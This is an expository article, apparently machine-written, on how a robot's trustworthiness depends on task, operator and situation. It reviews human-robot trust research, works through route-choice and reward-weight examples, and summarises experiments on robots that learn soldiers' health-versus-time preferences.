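# How the trustworthiness of a robot's actions depends on task, operator and situation

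## Trust, trustworthiness and preference between an operator and a robot

Many robots, including delivery vehicles, search-and-rescue machines and military ground vehicles, can take a short command from an operator, such as to go to a certain building, and choose the route, speed and distance from obstacles themselves. Researchers in human-robot interaction, a field between robotics and psychology, study when people are willing to leave these choices to the robot, and when they would be right to. They also study whether designers can decide in advance how a robot should behave if people are to trust it, or whether that depends on the operator, the task and the situation.

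Floyd, Drinkwater and Aha (2014), in *Case-Based Behavior Adaptation Using an Inverse Trust Metric*, describe a case in which an operator (the person who gives a robot its tasks and can interrupt or override it) tells a ground robot to drive from one place in a city to another. One operator wants it there as soon as possible, while another wants it to avoid bumping into anything. Both give the same command, which doesn't specify how fast to drive or how far to stay from obstacles.

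### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See (2004) define trust as a person's attitude that an agent will help them achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they could be harmed. The agent may be a machine or another person. In the city, the operator's goal is to get a parcel to the depot. Traffic and the robot's own driving make the outcome uncertain, and the operator is vulnerable because they will answer for any damage. Stuck, Tomlinson and Walker, who reviewed the main theories, conclude that people need trust only where a risk exists or they think one does. An operator who tests the robot in an empty, fenced yard therefore hardly needs to trust it.

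Because the definition refers to a person's own goals, the same drive can raise one operator's trust and lower another's. For example, a robot that clips two traffic cones but arrives early meets the goals of an operator in a hurry but not those of a cautious one. Lee and See sort the information that trust is based on into performance (what the machine does, and how reliably), process (how its algorithms work and whether they suit the situation) and purpose (what its designers built it for). An operator may know about a robot's performance, such as forty deliveries without incident, or only about its purpose, such as that it was designed for pavements.

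Lee and See discuss an older and widely used definition by Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, who studied organisations and defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to someone else's actions. Wagner, Robinette and Howard (2018), in *Modeling the Human-Robot Trust Phenomenon*, define it as a belief that the other party will act in a way that reduces a risk one has taken. They chose this definition partly because a program can represent beliefs and compute risks. They calculate the risk as the loss a person would suffer if let down, multiplied by the probability of that happening. For example, an operator who sends a robot with $400 of cargo, and thinks there is a one in twenty chance of losing it, accepts a risk of $20. How much risk is acceptable depends on the person.

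Researchers have not agreed on a definition of trust. *Trust and Trustworthiness from Human-Centered Perspective in HRI* (De Souza, Sousa and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 34 papers and found that ten did not define trust. About as many wrote their own definition, six used Lee and See's, and two used Mayer and colleagues'. Lee and See's definition has the advantage of separating what an operator thinks of a robot from what the operator does with it.

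Reliance is the operator's behaviour, such as following the robot's advice or leaving it unsupervised, whatever their attitude. Lee and See borrow a sequence from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour. Trust is an attitude, and factors such as workload, the operator's confidence in their own driving, and the effort of switching on the automation can affect whether it leads to action. Trustworthiness is the quality of deserving trust, which a robot can have whether or not anybody trusts it.

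Three days with the city robot show that trust, trustworthiness and reliance can each occur without the other two. On Monday the robot's map is out of date, and it would get stuck at a closed bridge if it drove itself. The operator does not know this and trusts the robot, but has no time to set up the autonomous mode and drives it by remote control. The robot is trusted, but it is neither trustworthy nor relied on. By Tuesday the operator has heard about the map and no longer trusts the robot, but sends it out alone because two other machines need attention and nobody else is free. The operator now relies on a robot that is neither trusted nor trustworthy. Overnight a technician loads a correct map, so on Wednesday the robot could make the trip by itself. The operator remembers Tuesday and takes the controls, so the robot is trustworthy but neither trusted nor relied on.

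This makes it risky to infer someone's attitude from their behaviour. Schlicker, Baum and colleagues (2025), in *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?*, point out that behaviour that looks like trust may come from time pressure or social conformity. The inference is even harder for evacuees, the people a robot offers to guide out of a building in an emergency. Much of the experimental work involves evacuees, who can choose whether to follow the robot but cannot override it. Wagner and colleagues consider their position significantly different from an operator's.

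### Calibrated trust and overtrust

An operator's trust is calibrated when it matches what the robot can do. Lee and See plot trust against capability, with calibrated trust as the diagonal. Below the diagonal, people trust a machine less than its capability warrants and leave good equipment unused. Some paper-mill operators, for instance, rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. Above the diagonal, people trust a machine more than its capability warrants. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* relied on a faulty navigation system while the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground.

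Lee and See use "overtrust" for excessive trust as an attitude and "misuse" for the behavior that results. With robots, the behavior does the damage, and an experimenter can observe it. It is therefore more useful to define overtrust as relying on a robot more than its abilities warrant. By this definition, Tuesday's operator overtrusted the robot despite judging its abilities accurately, which sounds odd but describes the danger correctly.

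An operator's trust can also match a robot's average performance but not its performance in the current situation. The city robot may follow its path well on an empty avenue but do badly in rain among pedestrians. Lee and See say that trust has high specificity when it reflects such differences, either between the machine's functions or from one moment to the next. They advise designers to aim for appropriate trust rather than greater trust, and to show operators how past performance depended on the situation.

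### What affects trust, and which parts of it are context

Hancock, Billings and colleagues (2011), in *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, pooled the experiments then available and sorted the influences on trust into robot, human and environmental factors. The robot's performance had the strongest association with trust, but the literature was small. Wagner and colleagues put the number of relevant articles at eleven.

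*A Review on Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (2021) lists two parts for each group. Robot factors include performance and attributes such as appearance. Human factors include a person's abilities and characteristics, and environmental factors include the team and the task. The scheme is still in use, but papers differ on which group some factors belong to. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) places culture among the human factors and mental workload among the environmental ones. Floyd and colleagues, who follow an earlier version of the scheme, reverse these placements.

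A different division is more convenient for deciding how a robot should behave. Context is everything besides the command that bears on how the robot should carry it out, and it consists of the operator, the task and the situation. The operator category covers human factors that stay with a person, such as skill or temperament. Environmental factors are divided between the task and the situation. The task is the kind of job, including what the robot is carrying and why. The situation is the circumstances of the moment, including time pressure, hazard, surroundings and people nearby. It also includes the operator's current workload. Robot factors are not part of context because they describe the robot being judged.

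The listed factors can change an operator's trust in a robot without necessarily changing what the operator wants. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions* notes that a more human-like robot may well win more trust, but a friendly voice gives nobody a reason to want a different route through the city. Experimenters have to test case by case whether a factor that affects trust also affects the operator's wishes.

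Hoff and Bashir (2015), in a review that is also called *Trust in Automation*, divided trust by its origin instead. They examined 101 papers containing 127 studies, from January 2002 to June 2013, and arrived at three layers:

- Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust automation, whatever the system and whatever the occasion. Some operators would send almost any robot out alone.
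- Situational trust depends on the external setting and on the person's state at the time. For cars, *Trust in automated vehicles* mentions overtaking, weather, light and road conditions, along with the user's self-confidence.
- Learned trust comes from knowledge of a particular system. Part of it is there before the first encounter, from reputation or from similar machines, and the rest develops during use.

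Dispositional trust is an operator factor, and so is learned trust, since the operator brings any history with this particular robot to the interaction. Situational trust covers both task and situation. These layers are less separate in practice. *Robot Capability and Intention in Trust-based Decisions across Tasks* (2019) combines situational and learned trust into one state that varies with the task. Miller, Kraus and colleagues (2021), in *More Than a Feeling*, had a humanoid household robot approach people twice and asked them about their trust and the distance they found comfortable. Their results favoured treating general propensity, initial trust and trust during use as distinct but connected, with anxiety partly mediating the effect of propensity on initial trust.

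Learned trust also depends on reliance. As Lee and See observe, operators cannot watch a machine that carries out actions unless they let it act. An operator who drives the city robot by hand every day cannot discover that its new map is good.

### Preferences and reward functions

Trust is an attitude towards the robot, whereas a preference is a ranking of the robot's possible behaviours from best to worst, with ties allowed. The ranking has to be consistent, so an operator who prefers a fast drive to a moderate one, and a moderate drive to a slow one, also prefers the fast drive to the slow one. An operator can have a firm preference without any trust that the robot will satisfy it.

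In the simulation that Floyd and colleagues built, a behaviour is a choice of speed together with a choice of how far to keep from obstacles. There are twenty settings of each and hence 400 behaviours, and no operator is going to write out a ranking of 400 items. Roboticists commonly use a reward function instead, a formula that scores outcomes so that the robot can choose the behaviour with the best score. The formula works on features, which are measurable aspects of behaviour, such as the minutes a drive takes or the number of collisions on the way. Each feature has a reward weight, the number that fixes how much one aim counts against another. For the two aims of saving time and avoiding collisions, the simplest version is

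score = −(time weight × minutes) − (collision weight × collisions)

with minus signs because both are things to avoid. Suppose the robot can cross the city in three ways, and suppose each minute costs one point. The table gives invented figures for three operators, who differ only in how many points a collision costs.

| Behaviour | Minutes | Expected collisions | Score if a collision costs 1 | Score if it costs 4 | Score if it costs 10 |
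|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | 5 | 2 | **−7** | −13 | −25 |
| Moderate | 8 | 0.5 | −8.5 | **−10** | −13 |
| Careful | 12 | 0 | −12 | −12 | **−12** |

The best score in each column is in bold. Each drive has the same features for all three operators, but each operator prefers a different drive. With a collision weight of 4 and a time weight of 1, the operator would accept up to four extra minutes to avoid one collision. Only the ratio of the weights matters, since doubling both doubles every score and doesn't change the ranking. With these figures, the quick drive scores best when avoiding a collision is worth less than two minutes, the careful drive when it is worth more than eight, and the moderate drive in between.

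A weighted sum cannot express every preference. If the moderate drive took ten minutes and had one collision, it would beat the quick drive only if a collision were worth more than five minutes, and the careful drive only if a collision were worth less than two minutes, so no pair of weights would put it first. An operator could still prefer it, for example because the parcel must arrive within ten minutes and the robot can survive one bump but not two. To capture that preference, the designer would have to add a feature, such as a penalty for arriving after the tenth minute. Anything the designer leaves out of the formula, such as a near miss with a cyclist, has no effect on the score.

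### Two senses of "trustworthy behaviour"

Floyd and colleagues call a behaviour trustworthy if the operator would trust a robot that behaved that way. Their robot has no access to the operator's attitude, so it estimates how much the operator trusts it from the commands it completes, the ones it fails and the ones the operator interrupts. When this "inverse trust estimate" reaches a set threshold, the robot classes its current behaviour as trustworthy.

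Lee and See call automation "trustworthy" if it performs efficiently and reliably, and "trustable" if it helps people trust it to the right degree. They note that designers may have to trade one against the other. For example, a very complex algorithm might drive the city robot better than a simple one but leave operators less sure when to depend on it.

Schlicker and colleagues distinguish perceived trustworthiness, which is a person's assessment of a system, from the actual trustworthiness that the person is trying to assess. People cannot observe actual trustworthiness directly, so they rely on cues such as test results, a colleague's recommendation or a human-like appearance, some of which may have no connection with how well the machine works. In their account, actual trustworthiness also varies from person to person, because it is the degree to which a system's characteristics meet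 a person's own standards for a particular task at a particular time. A diagnostic system that is right 85% of the time may deserve a novice's trust but not the trust of an expert who does better without it.

Both senses of trustworthy behaviour can therefore vary with the operator, but they are tested differently. An operator's objection is enough to show that a behaviour is not one the operator would trust. Whether a behaviour deserves trust depends on how the robot actually performs against the standards that apply, and the operator may be mistaken about that. Suppose the city robot passes pedestrians at speed with ten centimetres to spare and has so far been lucky. An operator who sees only the arrival times lets it finish every run, so its behaviour is trustworthy in the first sense. It is not trustworthy in the second sense if that operator's own standards include not endangering passers-by.

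## The argument that trustworthy behaviour cannot be fixed in advance

Floyd and colleagues doubted that a designer could build a robot that every operator would trust from the start. They extended the example of the two operators in the city by changing the situation. An operator who generally likes speed would probably want the robot to drive carefully if it were carrying hazardous material, and one who generally prefers careful driving would probably want speed in an emergency. So even if the designer knows in advance which of the two will be in charge, they can't tell from that alone how the robot should drive.

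Here "trustworthy" describes driving that the operator would trust, deservedly or not. The paper with the reversals says only that designing such behaviour in advance "may be impractical". Floyd, Drinkwater and Aha go further in a companion paper from the same year, *Adapting Autonomous Behavior Using an Inverse Trust Estimation*, where they write that trustworthy behaviour is "not something that can be programmed into an agent in advance". Both papers give equally tentative reasons: people's measure of trust may depend on the task, differ between people or change over time. These possibilities don't establish that programming trustworthy behaviour in advance is impossible, so it helps to write the argument out in full.

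### The premises and two possible conclusions

The argument has four premises:

1. Operators rank behaviours differently.
2. One operator's ranking changes with the task and the situation.
3. The designer cannot know which operators and situations the robot will meet.
4. The designer has to write a fixed rulebook before these are known. (A fixed rulebook is a set of rules for behaviour that nothing the robot learns after deployment will revise.)

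A context-free rule prescribes the same behaviour for a task regardless of the operator or situation. The weak conclusion, that no such rule suits everyone, is easy to confuse with the strong conclusion that no fixed rulebook is adequate, even one with many exceptions for dangerous cargo and emergencies.

### A worked example

Suppose the robot can reach the depot by a fast route, which takes 60 seconds with a 10% risk of a collision, or by a slow route, which takes 180 seconds with a 1% risk. With *a* as the time weight and *c* as the collision weight,

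expected cost = *a* × seconds + *c* × probability of a collision

and the operator prefers the cheaper route. A speed-minded operator with ordinary cargo might have *a* = 1 and *c* = 200. The fast route then costs 60 + 20 = 80 and the slow one 180 + 2 = 182. The table gives this case and three others, all with invented figures.

| Operator and circumstances | *a* | *c* | Fast route | Slow route | Choice |
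|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed-minded, ordinary cargo | 1 | 200 | 80 | 182 | Fast |
| Speed-minded, hazardous cargo | 1 | 5,000 | 560 | 230 | Slow |
| Cautious, ordinary cargo | 1 | 2,000 | 260 | 200 | Slow |
| Cautious, emergency | 10 | 2,000 | 800 | 1,820 | Fast |

The slow route takes 120 seconds longer and lowers the risk of a collision by nine percentage points. It is the better choice when 0.09*c* is more than 120*a*, that is, when the operator would accept a delay of more than about 1,333 seconds (22 minutes) to avoid one collision. The speed-minded operator would accept 200 seconds with ordinary cargo and 5,000 with hazardous cargo. The cautious operator would normally accept 2,000 seconds, but in an emergency, when each second matters ten times as much, would accept only 200, the same as the speed-minded operator with ordinary cargo.

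A change of cargo or urgency reverses the choice of route only if it is large enough. If the hazardous cargo raised the penalty for a collision only to 1,000, the speed-minded operator would still take the fast route, which would have a total penalty of 160, against 190 for the slower one. The cautious operator switches to the fast route once each second adds more than 1.5 points to the penalty.

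*Effect of Adapting to Human Preferences on Trust in Human-Robot Teaming* (2023) uses the same trade-off in a military setting. A soldier and a robot search a town for threats, and at each site the robot recommends whether to use an armoured robot, which keeps the soldier safe but takes extra time.

### How well the premises are supported

The premise that operators rank behaviours differently has plenty of support. *User-specific, Adaptable Safety Controllers Facilitate User Adoption in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2022) argues that, once a robot meets basic safety requirements, some people still want slower, less aggressive driving, while others accept faster driving that looks riskier. *Real-Time Adaptive Industrial Robots* (2024) compared a robot that adapted to the person working beside it with one that kept a constant speed and path. One participant thought the reduction in stress justified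 some loss of speed. Another felt more relaxed with the adaptive robot but expected the constant one to be more efficient, and a third liked the constant robot because it was predictable.

In *When Should Robots Intervene?* (2026), 32 people tried two robot systems. Fourteen preferred one, fifteen the other, and three had no clear preference, although the researchers had expected one of the systems to win. People may really have disagreed, or most may have hardly cared and picked more or less at random. Asking the same people again on another day would help show which, because people with real preferences would mostly give the same answer.

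The premise would be false if the same behaviour were the most trustworthy for every operator. *Tele-Traversability* (2026), which reviews how remotely operated ground robots judge terrain, proposes a measure that could test this. Its "personalization benefit" is roughly the percentage by which a model fitted to one operator outscores a generic model. If the generic model scored 80 and the personal one 88, the benefit would be 10%. A benefit consistently close to zero across operators would suggest that their differences are too small to matter to a designer.

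Floyd and colleagues offer much less support for the premise that the same operator's ranking changes with the task and situation. They present the reversals as likely but do not test them. For the general claim that trust varies with task, user and time, they cite *Impact of robot failures and feedback on real-time trust* (Desai, Kaniarasu and colleagues, 2013), which measured people's trust during a run as well as after it. Trust was slow to change, and the usual questionnaire at the end of a run missed the trust that people lost when the robot failed early on. The companion paper also cites *Effects of changing reliability on trust of robot systems* (2012), in which Desai, Medvedev and colleagues varied when the robot became unreliable. The timing affected both trust and how often people switched the autonomous mode on or off. In these experiments trust changed because the robot got worse,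 whereas in the reversals the robot works as well as before but the operator wants different behaviour from it.

In a survey about household robots, *Preserving Sense of Agency* (2025) found that over 90% of the participants who stressed that a task was low-risk ranked a fully autonomous robot or one they had programmed themselves first. For caregiving, participants generally preferred robots that were not autonomous. In the experiments in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018), people let a robot handle low-risk bottles even when they had little trust in it. Both results suggest that the stakes affect how much people leave to a robot, though this is a different choice from the one between a fast and a careful route. One participant in *Real-Time Adaptive Industrial Robots* did address speed, preferring the adaptive robot but saying that "it depends on the performance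 target", because the robot might be too slow.

A direct test would give the same operators all four deliveries in the table and record which route they chose for each. If no operator's choice changed between deliveries, the premise would be false for those deliveries, even if different operators chose different routes. The premise doesn't depend on why a choice changes. The operator's values may shift, or a crash with hazardous cargo may do more harm, but either way the ranking of the two routes changes.

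The premise about the designer's ignorance has two readings. In the first, a designer may not know whether a robot will ever carry hazardous material, but can still write a rule in case it does. Floyd and colleagues thought of hazardous cargo and emergencies without deploying anything, so another designer could too. In the second, the designer cannot even list the circumstances that might matter, which is a much more serious kind of ignorance.

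Economists and lawyers have long explained why such lists are incomplete, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) apply that explanation to machines in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*. A complete contract would state what to do in every state of the world. Real contracts leave gaps because their drafters cannot think of everything, covering every case costs too much, and some circumstances are impossible to observe, verify or describe clearly. A contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 looks complete, but the parties probably didn't mean it to apply if a hurricane destroys the crop. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that reward functions will routinely have gaps for similar reasons. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) makes the same point about language models and describes complete specifications as infeasible in practice.

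In *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that robots in open settings face tasks and contexts that combine in effectively unlimited ways, so nobody can specify or test them all beforehand. For example, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026), Waymo's driverless cars, which operate in 15 American cities, keep running into new situations that they have no script for.

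The premise fails in closed settings. If one operator uses a robot to carry parts between two machines behind a fence, the designer can ask that person what they want. Even in open settings, an unlimited number of situations doesn't necessarily require an unlimited number of rules. In the route example, the choice depends only on whether avoiding a collision is worth more or less than 1,333 seconds to the operator. A designer could sort most unforeseen situations correctly with a few questions about cargo and urgency.

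The last premise, that the designer writes a fixed rulebook before any of this is known, is true more or less by definition, but it is less clear which robots it applies to. The robot in *Interpreting Context-Aware Human Preferences for Multi-Objective Robot Navigation* (Sethuraman, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) has permanent rules to reach its goal and avoid collisions, which users cannot change. It also turns users' remarks into rules for particular circumstances, such as moving more slowly in dim light, and can revise these rules while it is running. Its rulebook is therefore not fixed, although the designers decided in advance that it would classify light as bright, gentle or low.

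Every learning robot has some fixed part. Floyd and colleagues decided beforehand how their robot would adapt, and they limited its speed to between 0.5 and 10 metres per second. Their claim that trustworthy behaviour cannot be programmed in advance must therefore be about how the robot drives within those limits.

### The weak conclusion

If suiting an operator means choosing the route that operator ranks first, the table is enough to establish the weak conclusion. "Always take the fast route" fails the speed-minded operator with hazardous cargo and the cautious operator with ordinary cargo. "Always take the slow route" fails in the other two cases. Treating hazardous cargo as a separate task with its own rule would not solve the problem for ordinary cargo, because the two operators still want different routes on an ordinary day, and the cautious operator wants a different route in an emergency.

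Either of the first two premises can support the conclusion without the other. If operators disagreed about which route is best, no single route would suit them all, even if none of them ever changed their minds. Nor would one route always suit a lone operator whose first choice changed in an emergency. The disagreement between operators must be about their first choice, because a context-free rule would satisfy operators who all ranked the same route first, even if they ranked the others differently.

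The conclusion is less secure if behaviour only has to be good enough to suit an operator. A middle route that took 110 seconds with a 3% risk would have costs of 116, 260, 170 and 1,160 in the four cases. These are never more than 45% above the lower-cost original route, and for the cautious operator with ordinary cargo the middle route is better than both. Always taking the fast route more than doubles the cost when the cargo is hazardous. If operators tolerate the middle route, a context-free rule may be enough.

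Floyd and colleagues' simulation has the same feature. It included a speed-focused operator, a safety-focused operator and a balanced one, who objected to delays as readily as the first and to collisions as readily as the second. A drive that satisfied the balanced operator should therefore have satisfied the other two as well, so a single well-chosen speed and distance from obstacles could have served all three.

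A fixed setting can also suit some operators and not others. *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (2024) simulated people who weighed their health against time, and compared a robot that learned their weights with one that always gave health a weight of 0.5. Simulated people who weighted health below 0.5 trusted both robots about equally, but one who weighted it at 0.7 trusted the learning robot much more.

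### What the strong conclusion needs

A fixed rulebook can contain conditional rules, which state when they apply, and four such rules would get every case in the table right. The cost formula would too, and a designer could write it in advance and never revise it, as long as someone gives the robot the right values of *a* and *c* for each delivery. The four premises don't rule out either approach, so the strong conclusion also requires the premise that the designer can neither write adequate conditions nor arrange for the robot to receive the missing information when it needs it.

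One way to defend this addition is to show that operators disagree about the conditions themselves. In *Learning Contextually-Adaptive Rewards via Calibrated Features* (2025), twelve people described how a robot's distance from a person, and from a stove, should depend on context. For distance from a person, six shared a general preference, two shared a variant of it and four had their own versions. For the stove, seven agreed and the other five each differed. When the stove was off, one user thought all positions equally good, while another still wanted the robot to avoid the space directly above it. Although the designer had foreseen that stoves can be on or off, no single rule could have suited both users.

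In their companion paper, Floyd and colleagues make a related objection to a system that estimates trust using rules written by experts. They point out that such rules may match the views of their author instead of the robot's operator, and that writing new ones for every task or operator may not be practical. The objection also applies to rules for driving. It is strongest where there are many operators who vary widely, and weak where most of them fall into a few types that a designer could describe.

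Another defence is that the robot may be unable to tell which condition holds. An operator may know that a parcel contains urgently needed medicine when nothing about the parcel or the street reveals it. *COMMET* (2025), a system for robots in the home, avoids this problem by taking an emergency level as an input. It gives a language model five example cases from a user, each with an emergency level, and asks it to predict which option the user would now prefer. The designers chose emergency as a category in advance but did not fix how the user would respond to it. If nobody supplied the level, a fixed rule about emergencies would be useless, but a robot that learns would also have trouble unless the operator's reactions revealed the emergency.

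The designer could also write a permanent rule that tells the robot to ask how urgent the task is, or give the operator a switch marked "fast" and "careful". The robot's behaviour would then follow the operator's wishes under a fixed rule. Floyd and colleagues reply that questions may be impractical when time is short, or when the next chance to ask is far off, as it may be on a search-and-rescue mission lasting several days. This is a good reason not to rely on questions during such a mission, but a weaker objection to a switch that the operator sets when giving the command, unless the situation changes afterwards.

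Even if the strong conclusion is right, some rules can stay fixed. Kim and colleagues think static rules are insufficient for robots in open settings, but they also want a separate safety layer that the rest of the robot's software cannot bypass. This layer would enforce physical limits, such as avoiding collisions and keeping contact forces safe, however much the robot's other behaviour adapts.

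## How operators differ from one another

A robot can treat all operators alike with little loss if most of them would choose the same route or hardly mind which one they get. Testing whether operators want different things therefore involves measuring how much their preferences differ and what happens when a robot acts on the wrong ones. Shreyas Bhat, Joseph Lyons, Cong Shi and Jessie Yang have studied this in the most detail, using the town search in which a soldier has to balance health against time.

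### The search mission and its two weights

A participant plays a soldier in a simulation like a video game. At each site, a drone reports the probability that gunmen are inside, and the robot then advises whether to use the armoured robot. In the main experiments, deploying the armoured robot took about 15 seconds, and a soldier who met a threat without it lost five points of health. The participant can ignore the advice, and after every site they move a slider to show how much they trust it.

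*Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* gives both the soldier and the advising robot a reward function with one weight for health lost and another for time lost. The two weights add up to 1, so the health weight determines the other. In the paper's simulations, an injury takes away 10 units of health and deploying the armoured robot takes 10 units of time. A soldier with a health weight of 0.8 therefore loses 8 points by getting hurt and 2 by waiting for the robot, and should wait whenever the probability of a threat is above 25%. With a health weight of 0.6, the soldier should wait only when that probability is above 67%. With a weight of 0.5 or less, the soldier loses at least as many points by waiting as by getting hurt, so waiting is never worthwhile.

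### How the robot estimates an operator's weight

The robot does not know the soldier's health weight, so it assigns a probability to each possible value and updates these probabilities after each choice the soldier makes. Using Bayes' rule, it multiplies the probability of each value by the probability that a soldier with that weight would make that choice, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Researchers call this method Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning because it works backwards from someone's choices to their reward function.

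The robot also needs a model of how people respond to advice. In this one, the soldier simply follows the recommendation with a probability equal to their trust, *t*. Otherwise they decide for themselves, and usually pick the option with the better expected reward. If *A* is the expected reward of the recommended option and *B* that of the other, the probability that someone deciding for themselves picks the recommended option is

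*q* = e^*A* / (e^*A* + e^*B*)

and so

probability of accepting = *t* + (1 − *t*) × *q*

probability of rejecting = (1 − *t*) × (1 − *q*)

Suppose the drone reports an 80% chance of a threat, the robot recommends the armoured robot, and the soldier's trust is 0.6. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose the robot considers only three health weights, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and initially treats them as equally likely. For a soldier with a weight of 0.6, the weighted loss is 0.4 × 10 = 4 with the armoured robot and 0.6 × 10 × 0.8 = 4.8 on average without it. This makes *q* 0.69, so the soldier would accept with probability 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.69 = 0.876 and reject with probability 0.124. The table gives the same calculation for all three weights.

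| Health weight | *q* | Chance of accepting | Chance of rejecting | Robot's probability after acceptance | Robot's probability after rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.06 | 0.623 | 0.377 | 25.0% | 74.5% |
| 0.6 | 0.69 | 0.876 | 0.124 | 35.1% | 24.5% |
| 0.8 | 0.99 | 0.995 | 0.005 | 39.9% | 1.0% |

The robot uses the average of this distribution as its estimate, which starts at 0.60 and rises to 0.63 if the soldier accepts its advice or falls to 0.45 if they reject it. The robot learns less from acceptance because a soldier who trusts it will often accept whatever their weight is. If trust were 0.9, acceptance would raise the estimate only to 0.61. A robot that learns this way therefore learns slowly from an operator who trusts it and follows its advice.

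The model of trust keeps two running totals for each person, one for successes and one for failures. The starting totals and the amounts added after each result differ from person to person. The expected level of trust is the success total divided by the sum of the two. A recommendation counts as a success if it turned out at least as well as the alternative would have, judged by the soldier's own weights. For example, if the totals are 6 and 4, trust is 0.6. If each new result adds 2 to its total, a success raises trust to 8/12, or 0.67, and a failure lowers it to 6/12, or 0.5.

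### When mismatched weights cost trust

In simulated missions with many combinations of weights for the soldier and the robot, trust could end very low when one was cautious and the other took risks. The loss of trust was much larger when each site had a 70% chance of holding a threat than when the chance was 30%. In a fairly safe town, a cautious soldier can work well with a risk-taking robot because its advice to walk straight in rarely leads to injury.

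Even when the soldier's and the robot's weights matched, trust was generally very low if both were extremely cautious. Suppose both have a health weight of 0.95 and the drone reports a 20% chance of a threat. Deploying the armoured robot gives a weighted loss of 0.05 × 10 = 0.5, while going in without it gives an average loss of 0.95 × 10 × 0.2 = 1.9, so by the soldier's own standards the robot should recommend deployment. But four times out of five the site is empty, and the soldier, having lost time for nothing, counts the recommendation as a failure even though it was the right advice when the robot gave it.

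*Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* suggests that robots might do better to compromise between the operator's weights and their own. For the two cautious partners, this could increase trust by giving advice that serves the soldier's own priorities less well. Explaining why the robot recommended deployment might work better, since the soldier mistakenly judges advice only by its outcome.

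These results depend on the model, because the simulated soldiers made decisions exactly as the robot assumed they would. Real participants might forgive a precaution that proved unnecessary, or might respond less predictably to trust and reward.

### What a mismatch cost real participants

The team then tested three robots on 24 students at the University of Michigan. Each student completed three missions of 40 sites, 23 of which had threats, without knowing which robot was advising them. One robot assumed that the student shared its weights. Another learned the student's weights and used them to predict the student's trust and choices, but still based its recommendations on its own weights. The third learned the student's weights and adopted them.

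| Average result | Assumed shared weights | Learned weights but kept its own | Learned and adopted weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust over the mission (0 to 1) | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Trust after the last site (0 to 1) | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.64 |
| Choices that matched the advice, out of 40 | 28.2 | 28.7 | 35.6 |
| Intention to rely on the robot (seven-point scale) | 2.16 | 2.38 | 3.58 |
| Workload | 38.2 | 39.8 | 31.1 |
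| Team performance | 45.9 | 49.1 | 51.6 |

The students trusted the adaptive robot significantly more than the other two robots. Their trust barely changed when a robot learned their weights but didn't act on them. The adaptive robot also reduced workload, and students felt less frustrated and thought they had performed better with it.

Team performance did not differ significantly between the robots. The researchers calculated it from the health and time remaining at the end, weighted by the preferences each student had reported before the mission. They think the scores were similar because the students could see the drone's reading and the search times, so they could make good decisions without the robot. A mismatch might reduce performance more when operators cannot check the advice themselves. Scores also varied widely between students, so an experiment with 24 people could easily have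 missed a moderate effect.

*Building trust between humans and robots when managing conflicting objectives*, a University of Michigan news article about the research, says that team performance improved. The experiment supports only an improvement in how well the students thought they had done.

The earlier report, *Effect of Adapting to Human Preferences on Trust in Human-Robot Teaming*, found that trust among 12 engineering students was highest in the adaptive robot. The team was still collecting data, and the later study's 24 participants may include these 12, so the earlier result may not be independent confirmation.

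### When a good starting assumption does as well

The low trust in the two other robots does not show that students wanted different things from one another. In the 12-person report, the researchers at first treated all health weights as equally likely, and they used the same distribution, which averages 0.5, to set the weights of the robots that did not adapt. With the costs used in the simulation, a robot with a weight of 0.5 would never have a reason to recommend the armoured robot. The researchers expect most people in this scenario to care more about health than time, so such a robot could be wrong for almost everyone in the same way.

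In *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction*, Bhat and Shi (2023) tested robots with a better starting assumption. A further 30 students worked with robots whose starting weights were based on earlier participants' choices and favoured health. Average trust was 0.73 for the robot that never learned, 0.71 for the one that learned but kept its own weights, and 0.72 for the one that adapted. The differences in trust were not significant, and neither were those in workload, team performance or agreement with the robot's advice.

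Students intended to rely less on the adaptive robot than on the one that never learned, with average ratings of 3.70 and 4.34 on the seven-point scale. This was the only significant difference. Bhat and Shi suspect that the small adjustments made the robot less predictable without bringing its weights much closer to the student's.

For these students, one well-chosen weight worked as well as one learned for each person. This counts against the premise that operators want different things, at least for this mission and a group from a single university. The researchers think personal learning would matter more in a more varied population, where a good average is harder to find and suits fewer people. It might also matter more in a task where people don't favour one of the two aims so strongly.

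People with different weights may also make the same choices. In the simulation, the drone's readings cluster around 10% at sites without a threat and 90% at sites with one. If the readings were exactly 10% and 90%, everybody with a health weight between 0.53 and 0.90 should go straight in at 10% and wait at 90%. The same advice would suit all these people, despite their very different reward functions. Their best choices would differ only at sites with intermediate readings.

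The learning method also assumes that an operator's weight stays the same throughout a mission. But someone running out of time may start taking more risks, according to the University of Michigan article. Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Learning State Dependence of Reward Weights on Trust*, used an online study to learn weights that vary with the state of the mission. In simulations, a robot with these weights earned more trust and achieved better team performance than one with constant weights, especially when missions passed through a wider range of states. The team has not yet tested these weights with people working with a robot. If the result holds there too, some apparent differences between operators may come from observing them at different moments.

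### Operators who want the same thing but trust differently

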